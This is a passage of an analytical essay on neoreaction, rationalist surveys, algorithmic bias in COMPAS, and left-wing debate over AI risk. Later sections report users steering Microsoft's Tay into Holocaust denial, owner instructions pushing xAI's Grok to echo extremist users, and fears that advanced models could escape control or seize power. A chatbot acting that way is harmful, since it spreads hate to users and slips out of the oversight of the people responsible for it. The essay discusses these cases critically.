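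Several users who replied to the announcement were glad that arguments about "race realism" would move elsewhere. A Russian user wanted to respond to a contributor's praise of Vladimir Putin's efficiency by describing the corruption and decay around him, but found emailing the editors too much trouble. Others looked forward to a proper left-wing rebuttal.

### What the surveys show

LessWrong's users surveyed themselves almost every year, with detailed questions about politics. The figures below come from *2012 Survey Results*, *2014 Survey Results* and *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The 2016 row covers only the people included in a table about charitable donations.

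| Year | People counted | Neoreactionary | Share | Conservative, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30 (option read "reactionary") | 2.5% | 24 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 29 | 1.9% | 23 |
| 2016 | 1,515 | 28 | 1.8% | 38 |

In 2012, 19 people called themselves "Moldbuggian" on another question that let them write in their own label. Progressives made up 36 percent of that year's sample, and in 2014 social democrats were the largest group. So the typical LessWrong reader was on the left or a libertarian, and about one in fifty was a neoreactionary. Even that may be an overestimate, because Alexander's surveys of his own blog's readers long gave Singapore as the example of neoreaction, and when he substituted Yarvin's writings in 2022, the share of neoreactionaries fell by more than half.

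The 30 neoreactionaries in the 2012 survey were a small share of LessWrong but may have been a much larger share of their own movement, which Alexander puts at "a few hundred very online people". If it had 500 members, those 30 were 6 percent of them, and the survey's organiser believed he had reached only a small part of the community. If he had reached a third of it, LessWrong would have had about 90 neoreactionaries, nearly a fifth of the movement. The site could therefore have been one of the main places to find neoreactionaries even if 98 percent of its users were not. They also outnumbered conservatives there in two of the three years, when almost anywhere else conservatives would outnumber them by thousands to one, so something about LessWrong suited them even if most of its users did not.

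Haider could have made more of another question. In 2014 respondents rated their agreement with "human biodiversity", the far right's usual euphemism for inherited differences in ability between races, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93, just under the midpoint, but at least a quarter of the 1,321 people who answered chose 4 or 5. That is more than 330 people, compared with 29 neoreactionaries. The phrase is ambiguous, because the anthropologist Jonathan Marks coined it in the 1990s for work that denied any genetic basis to racial hierarchy, and some respondents may have taken it to mean only ordinary human variety. But those who favoured it tended to dislike feminism and social justice, which suggests that many understood the political meaning. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), from the same month as Haider's essay, readers of Alexander's blog rated human biodiversity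 2.7 and Donald Trump 1.7.

Many rationalists were open to an idea that neoreactionaries also held, but very few joined the movement, and the leading rationalist writers were among its best-known opponents. Haider quotes Yudkowsky as writing, "I am actively hostile to neoreaction." Alexander wrote the Anti-Reactionary FAQ, a 30,000-word rebuttal that Haider does not mention. Alexander says he came to regret it, because both supporters and opponents of neoreaction assumed that anyone who took it so seriously must like it, and the opponents harassed him.

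Alexander concedes that neoreaction contained "a few interesting ideas" among many terrible ones. He agrees that Americans were once better at providing cheap housing and public infrastructure, and he thinks well of charter cities, zones that a poor country hands over to a company to develop. These keep something of Yarvin's idea of exit, but the host country stays responsible for human rights. I don't think it is fair to call this a milder form of neoreaction, because Yarvin leaves out precisely that protection of residents against their ruler.

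Haider's argument about machines depends on what the people who build AI believe. Anissimov handled publicity at MIRI, and nothing in Haider's account shows that his politics affected its research. The surveys also provide little evidence, because only 42 respondents to the 2014 survey listed AI as their field, in or outside universities, and the published results do not report their politics separately.

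### Does belief in merit lead to Land?

Haider's other claim, that neoreactionaries only take respectable opinion to its logical conclusion, does not depend on LessWrong. He picks his examples to embarrass the magazines that had treated Yarvin as a novelty. When The Atlantic described Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, as a radical who believed in a clash of civilizations, Haider replied that the magazine had introduced the phrase itself, in Bernard Lewis's "The Roots of Muslim Rage". This is a good criticism of The Atlantic, but it connects only weakly to neoreaction, because someone can believe that Islam and the West are in conflict and still want more democracy in both.

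Haider's discussion of the company-state is better. Trump promised to run the country as he had run his company, and Haider finds the same wish in an 1887 essay by Woodrow Wilson on public administration. Many mayors have said something similar, but Yarvin adds a proposal to abolish the elections in which voters could remove such a leader.

The serious case is Land's position on race, which he calls "hyperracism". He believes that human "sub-species" differ in typical ability, but thinks white nationalists are wrong to sort people by race alone. He would sort them by socioeconomic status instead, which he calls "a strong proxy for IQ". In his view, a meritocracy moves clever people to the top, where they have children with one another and over time become a "genetically self-filtering elite", mostly white and Asian. He expects the colonisation of space to filter them further.

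Haider answers that Land mistakes the results of history for the results of biology. If a country has kept a group out of schools and good jobs for generations, the group's members will be poorer, and their poverty is not evidence about their genes. In 2014, the science journalist Nicholas Wade made an argument closely related to Land's in *A Troublesome Inheritance*, which explained the rise of the West partly by differences between "three major races". More than 100 population geneticists wrote to the New York Times that their field offered "no support" for Wade's conjectures and that he had misused their research. Their letter was about race and world history, so it does not directly address Land's claims about class.

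Those claims have their own problem, because a class could become anything like a sub-species only if its members had children almost entirely with one another for a very long time. A real meritocracy would keep interrupting this, as bright children of poor parents moved up and dull children of rich parents moved down. If the elite prevented that movement, it would be an aristocracy whose members owed their positions to their parents.

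Believing in merit could lead a liberal to Land's position if she thinks American society already rewards ability fairly. She has to explain why black Americans are poorer on average than white Americans, and because she has ruled out present unfairness, she will have to look for the cause in the people themselves, in their culture or genes. Haider is right that her view of American society leaves room for the argument of *The Bell Curve*, and that comfortable people often hold this view without noticing.

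But a liberal can believe that jobs should go to the most able people and deny that they do now. That is the usual argument for anti-discrimination laws and better schools. She can cite unequal results as evidence of unfairness, so her belief in merit gives her a reason to change society. Even perfectly fair competition for jobs would not support Yarvin's conclusion about government. Patients want the best surgeon to operate, but they don't think she should cast their votes. Haider's argument therefore works against people who think the competition is already fair, but he needs a separate argument against those who want to make it fair, and he doesn't give one.

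Some of his evidence even suggests that neoreaction did add something. He notes that Kevin Williamson of National Review had cited Yarvin by name, and that the columnists Rod Dreher and Ross Douthat had both referred to the Cathedral. These mainstream writers would have had little reason to borrow from neoreaction if it had added nothing.

### From the blog to the White House

Shortly after Trump's inauguration in 2017, Politico reported, citing an unnamed source, that Yarvin had "opened up a line to the White House" and was communicating with Bannon through an intermediary. Yarvin told Vox the same day that the idea was "preposterous" and that he had never met Bannon or communicated with him, "directly or indirectly". When The Atlantic asked about the intermediary a few days later, he named a Twitter user who described himself as a "Nationalist, Fascist, Nudist Bodybuilder!" Haider leaves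 the matter open, which was right given that the evidence was a single anonymous source and a joke. Yarvin also told Vox that he would choose Elon Musk as America's chief executive and king.

Ten years after first encountering neoreaction, Alexander called it "stillborn". He argued that its followers had wanted competent elites to rule ordinary people, but then Trump won by promising ordinary people revenge on the elites. The alt-right attracted young people instead, and Yarvin stopped using the name and began praising democracy as a way to elect a strong leader who could then ignore it.

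This is a fair account of the blogs' decline, but it badly underrates Yarvin. In January 2025, the headline of a New York Times column by Jamelle Bouie, listed in China Heritage's *Contra Trump*, called him "America's Most Famous Monarchist". By then Trump was back in office, with Vance as vice president. Musk was soon cutting federal agencies through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and Kofman's (2025) New Yorker profile, *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*, described Yarvin's ideas as "surrealized in DOGE". Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, calls him one of the American right's most influential intellectuals and says he has influenced "powerful figures in the Trump administration". Rosenberg considers Yarvin original because he combines anti-democratic theory with a view of society as a kind of computer, which is consistent with his early description of violence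 as an engineering problem.

It is easier to show that Yarvin influenced officials than that he influenced what they do. Presidents wanted to dismiss civil servants long before Yarvin was known, and Musk had his own reasons to dislike regulators. Yarvin himself was disappointed. Two days after the 2024 election he told his readers to enjoy the moment while it lasted, and Kofman reports that he dismissed the administration's first months as a "vibes coup", too timid to survive the backlash he expected.

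## The turn to present-day AI, and how the essay was received

Haider's main evidence that machines take on their makers' politics comes near the end of his Viewpoint Magazine essay. He quotes a warning from a report by Artificial Intelligence Now, a symposium on AI's effects on society, that AI systems "may reflect back the characteristics of such data, including any biases". Two sentences later he writes that "the values of the programmer" shape what the machine produces, although the warning is about data. For example, a program that learns from a company's old hiring decisions will reproduce the habits of managers its programmer never met.

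He does the same with Deep Dream, the Google image program that finds eyes and dogs everywhere. He says it shows the "desires, conscious and unconscious" of its creators, just after explaining that Google had trained it to recognise faces and tell kinds of pets apart. That training is enough to explain the dogs, whether or not anyone at Google desired them.

A machine's politics can come from the examples it learned from, the people who use it, or the owners who decide what it is for. Haider is wrong to treat evidence of any of these influences as evidence about the owners and builders, as his two best-known cases show.

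### Tay

Microsoft modelled its chatbot Tay on a teenage girl and meant it to be, in Haider's words, "the most innocuous AI possible". Its first tweets were small talk and the lyrics to "Never Gonna Give You Up". Then users of the message board 4chan began teaching it to say other things. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in its 16 hours on Twitter, about a hundred a minute, which was far too many for anyone to read before they went out.

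If makers passed their values on to their machines, Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have stayed pleasant. Its Holocaust denial came from its users. Microsoft was certainly to blame for letting a program learn in public from strangers, and that carelessness could be called a kind of value, but it is very different from neoreaction. Tay is better evidence for AI-safety researchers' worry that builders may fail to get their intentions into a machine at all.

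### The recidivism scores

Haider's other case is COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sold to American courts and jails. It uses a questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept only those whom the county had scored before trial, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The percentages below come from their figures.

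| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Haider and Northpointe, the program's maker, both cite correct numbers. Haider reports that the program wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants (the third row). According to ProPublica, Northpointe replied that its test was unbiased because it predicted equally well for both races (roughly the last row).

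Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same rate of new arrests. The score should be calibrated, so that among people with a 30 percent score, 30 percent of each group are rearrested. People who are not rearrested should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who are.

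The Broward figures show how this happens. Across all defendants, COMPAS rated 63 percent of those with a new arrest as higher risk, and 61 percent of those it rated higher risk had a new arrest. Suppose both rates had been the same for black and white defendants. COMPAS would then have rated about 1,200 of the 1,901 black defendants with a new arrest as higher risk. For only 61 percent of its higher-risk ratings to be right, it must also have given that rating to about 750 of the 1,795 black defendants without a new arrest, or 42 percent. The same calculation for white defendants gives 26 percent. So about three quarters of the gap that Haider cites would have appeared even with equal treatment in this sense, because the tool was mediocre and the arrest rates differed.

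ProPublica's reporters also found a disparity that may matter. After they controlled for age, sex, earlier crimes and whether the person had reoffended, black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial way round the theorem. It keeps the COMPAS scores calibrated but adjusts the labels that go with them, so that the labels are wrong equally often for both races. As a result, a "higher risk" label signals a greater chance of arrest for a black defendant than for a white one. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and it is fair to ask, as Haider would, why that should be a software company.

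The arrest rates themselves are suspect as a measure of crime. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, more of the offences there will end in arrest, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce the difference. Haider was right to fear this, but it would happen whatever the politics of the people at Northpointe.

The customer's choice of test also matters. Within two years, 47.5 percent of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

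### Grok

The best recent evidence for Haider's claim about owners comes from Elon Musk, whom he singled out in 2017. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that Musk had promised a few days earlier that an update would improve Grok's answers "significantly".

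In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI blamed a change to code that was "independent of the underlying language model". The instructions this change gave Grok included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and, according to The New Arab, replying "just like a human". xAI said these instructions led Grok to pick up the extremist views of the users it was answering.

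If that account is accurate, the training data cannot explain the outburst, because the model was the same before and after. The owner's instructions made the outburst possible, and users then prompted it. The account is xAI's own, and the company called those instructions unintended. Its replacement instructions were deliberate, though. The Decoder reports that they told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always to assume the media is biased.

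Musk also complained that month, in a post that Maginative quotes, that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing rubbish and a much smaller right-wing one. He didn't measure this. A proper test would put the same political questions to several companies' models, then change the owners' instructions and ask again. Still, the complaint shows that Musk couldn't give his model his values just by building it, and had to work against the text it had learned from.

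Owners can shift a machine's politics, and a politically motivated owner of a popular chatbot is a real danger. Haider deserves credit for seeing that early. But he also wrote that the community building the machines was "openly totalitarian", and his evidence for a general trend was that Silicon Valley's political action committees had shifted their donations toward the Republicans in 2016. That is weak evidence, because many people donate to Republicans without wanting to abolish elections.

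### Haider and the left accelerationists

If the owners are the problem, one answer is to take the technology from them and use it better. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued for something like this in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). Land thinks the left holds capitalism back, whereas Williams and Srnicek think capitalism holds technology back or directs it at "needlessly narrow ends". They complain that people get "marginally better consumer gadgetry" instead of space travel. They want a social democratic programme to direct the same productive forces.

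Haider treats them with respect. He distinguishes their view from the cruder idea that the left should make capitalism as destructive as possible and hope for a revolution. He even calls their remark about gadgetry "undeniably true", which is odd in an essay that opens with a "paradigm-shifting" advance in machine translation.

Part of his objection is that the question of who owns and builds the existing machines is more urgent. He also borrows the critic Jason Smith's argument that technological development increasingly reflects "capitalist value-relations". For example, if managers designed a warehouse system to get the most work out of each employee, state ownership would not make that system egalitarian. Speeding up that kind of development may bring mass unemployment and ecological ruin rather than luxury for all.

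This second argument is the better one, but it complicates Haider's own question. If the values are in the design, changing the owner will not remove them. Nationalising Northpointe, for example, would not change the arrest records behind COMPAS, and the sheriff's office that used the scores was already a public body. But if changing the owner is enough, Williams and Srnicek have a workable plan. Haider avoids this choice by calling for the whole machine to be shut down, without saying which machines he would want to keep. He could defend his question more modestly by arguing that a public owner could decide not to jail anyone on the basis of a score, which a company that sells scores is unlikely to suggest.

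### The shoggoth and the economist

Haider closes with a comparison from Benjamin Noys's *Malign Velocities*, which likens Land's capitalism to H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoth, a shapeless "beast of burden" covered in eyes. In Lovecraft's story, an ancient race created the shoggoths as slaves, and they eventually rebelled. Noys thinks accelerationists are so taken with the creature's liquid power that they forget the slavery and the revolt. Haider extends the point to AI, where talk of alien intelligences can hide the people who own the machines and the people who work for them. He quotes a Tesla employee who felt he was working for "a company of the future under working conditions of the past".

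It is a good use of the image but a risky one for Haider, because a story about manufactured servants who turn on their makers is also about losing control of a technology.

Haider's last source is Andrew McAfee, an MIT economist who spoke at the opening of the Asilomar conference on AI principles. (Haider dates the conference to February 2017, but it took place in January.) McAfee dismissed "Terminator scenarios" and presented figures showing that jobs were growing at the top and bottom of the income scale while the middle shrank. On current trends, he said, "people are going to rise up well before the machines do." AI researchers later warned him in the hallways that his figures understated how fast AI would widen the gap between classes.

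Haider takes this as a reason to forget about killer robots. But McAfee's line is about which will come first, and an uprising over wages would not make a later AI accident less likely. The hallway conversations also count against Haider's choice between the two worries, because these researchers had come to discuss how to keep AI beneficial and were more alarmed about inequality than the economist was.

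There is reason to worry about controlling AI even if no robot wants to kill. The danger is closer to a far more capable Tay, a system that its makers cannot keep to their intentions. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Anthropic executives as scared by their model Mythos's ability to defeat cybersecurity, and by the possibility that advanced systems will escape human control. The article treats these as technical matters and contrasts them with AI's threat to social relations, much as Haider would. But a system that escaped its owner's control could do a lot of damage to social relations.

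### Readers and citations

The essay received modest attention. *Neoreactionism*, a post on the art publisher e-flux's discussion site, e-flux Conversations, reprinted the passage on exit and seasteading. The post credits Haider with showing that neoreaction is "a central element of the Republican Party", but that is not his argument, and he devotes at least as much effort to The Atlantic and The New Republic as to the party.

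Ordinary readers in the MetaFilter thread *In its house at R'lyeh, dead AI waits Deep Dreaming* (February 2018) enjoyed the essay but doubted parts of it. One liked the section on Roko's basilisk but did not see the connections to neoreaction and capitalism "quite as strongly as the author apparently does". Another said, correctly, that Haider had Deep Dream backwards, because the program treats a neural network as a limited tool and helps people understand its inner workings. The same reader objected to the phrase "White Flight to Mars", rightly pointing out that Mars is "a lousy escape plan for billionaires". Several others thought Musk did not belong in the same category as Peter Thiel, a view that is harder to defend now.

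Two readers said that the essay covered the same material as *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book by the critic Sandifer, and one called the essay "basically a precis". Haider does not mention the book, and the similar subject does not show that he had read it. Others were also writing about neoreaction. Ten months before Haider's essay appeared, *The Silicon Ideology* (Armistead, 2016) described it as a "new, strange variant of fascism" from the centres of technology.

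Sandifer's book provoked the rationalists. During its Kickstarter campaign, Sandifer offered review copies to any rationalist or neoreactionary who wanted to attack it, and collected the results in Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*. They included a long, mixed series of posts by the blogger nostalgebraist and a parody in about ten parts. Yudkowsky told people to stop talking about the book and would not write its title. He had also tried to stop discussion of the basilisk, which had not worked well.

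Means and Slater (2019) cite Haider's essay in *The dark mirror of capital*, an academic article about the future of education. They trace neoreaction to the distinct culture of Silicon Valley and treat it as evidence that neoliberalism is in crisis and that something more authoritarian could replace it. Their view is close to Haider's, but they also cite Yuk Hui's 2017 essay, Thiel and several journalists on the subject, so citing his essay does not show that they got the idea from it.

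### The left and loss of control

Many left-wing critics have since argued, as Haider did, from the beliefs of AI's builders to the dangers of AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named those beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and rationalism. Watkins uses the term against Yudkowsky and notes that Thiel was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute. This funding is a firmer link between LessWrong and Silicon Valley money than most of those Haider draws. But it is a poor guide to what either man thinks today, since Thiel has said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist" and Yudkowsky thinks that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

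Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that talk of AI catastrophe serves the industry. The leading companies warn of terrible dangers and suggest that only companies like themselves should be licensed to build the technology. That is a good reason to distrust their policy proposals, but a company can profit from a true warning. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the usual argument for AI risk is only that such software might seize power as a means to its goal.

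Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares fears of AI to the Book of Revelation, with its warning, its time of trial and its paradise for the chosen. Thelot concludes that such warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". The resemblance is real, and Thelot's question about who gets to be saved is worth asking billionaires. But the resemblance doesn't show that the danger is unreal. One of Thelot's own examples, scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, fits the same pattern, and that is no reason for astronomers to stop looking for asteroids.

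Other socialists start from different views of AI. A writer in Against the Current (2026) considers "artificial intelligence" a meaningless marketing term. An essay on the website of the Marxist journal Historical Materialism opens with its author's fear that AI will be "a key tool" in killing and maiming people. This describes AI as a tool, so the fear is of the people who use it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in Jacobin, goes a step further than Haider was willing to go. Lovely takes seriously the warnings of researchers who fear that AI could cause human extinction, and gives them a socialist explanation. In this account, AI companies see themselves as in a race, so they cut corners on safety to win market share, and they have no workable plan for understanding what they build. Private ownership is therefore one of the main reasons people might lose control of AI, and a socialist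 can worry about both problems. Haider's Marxism is compatible with this view, because the competition that drives factory owners to buy new machines can also drive an AI company to release one that it does not understand.
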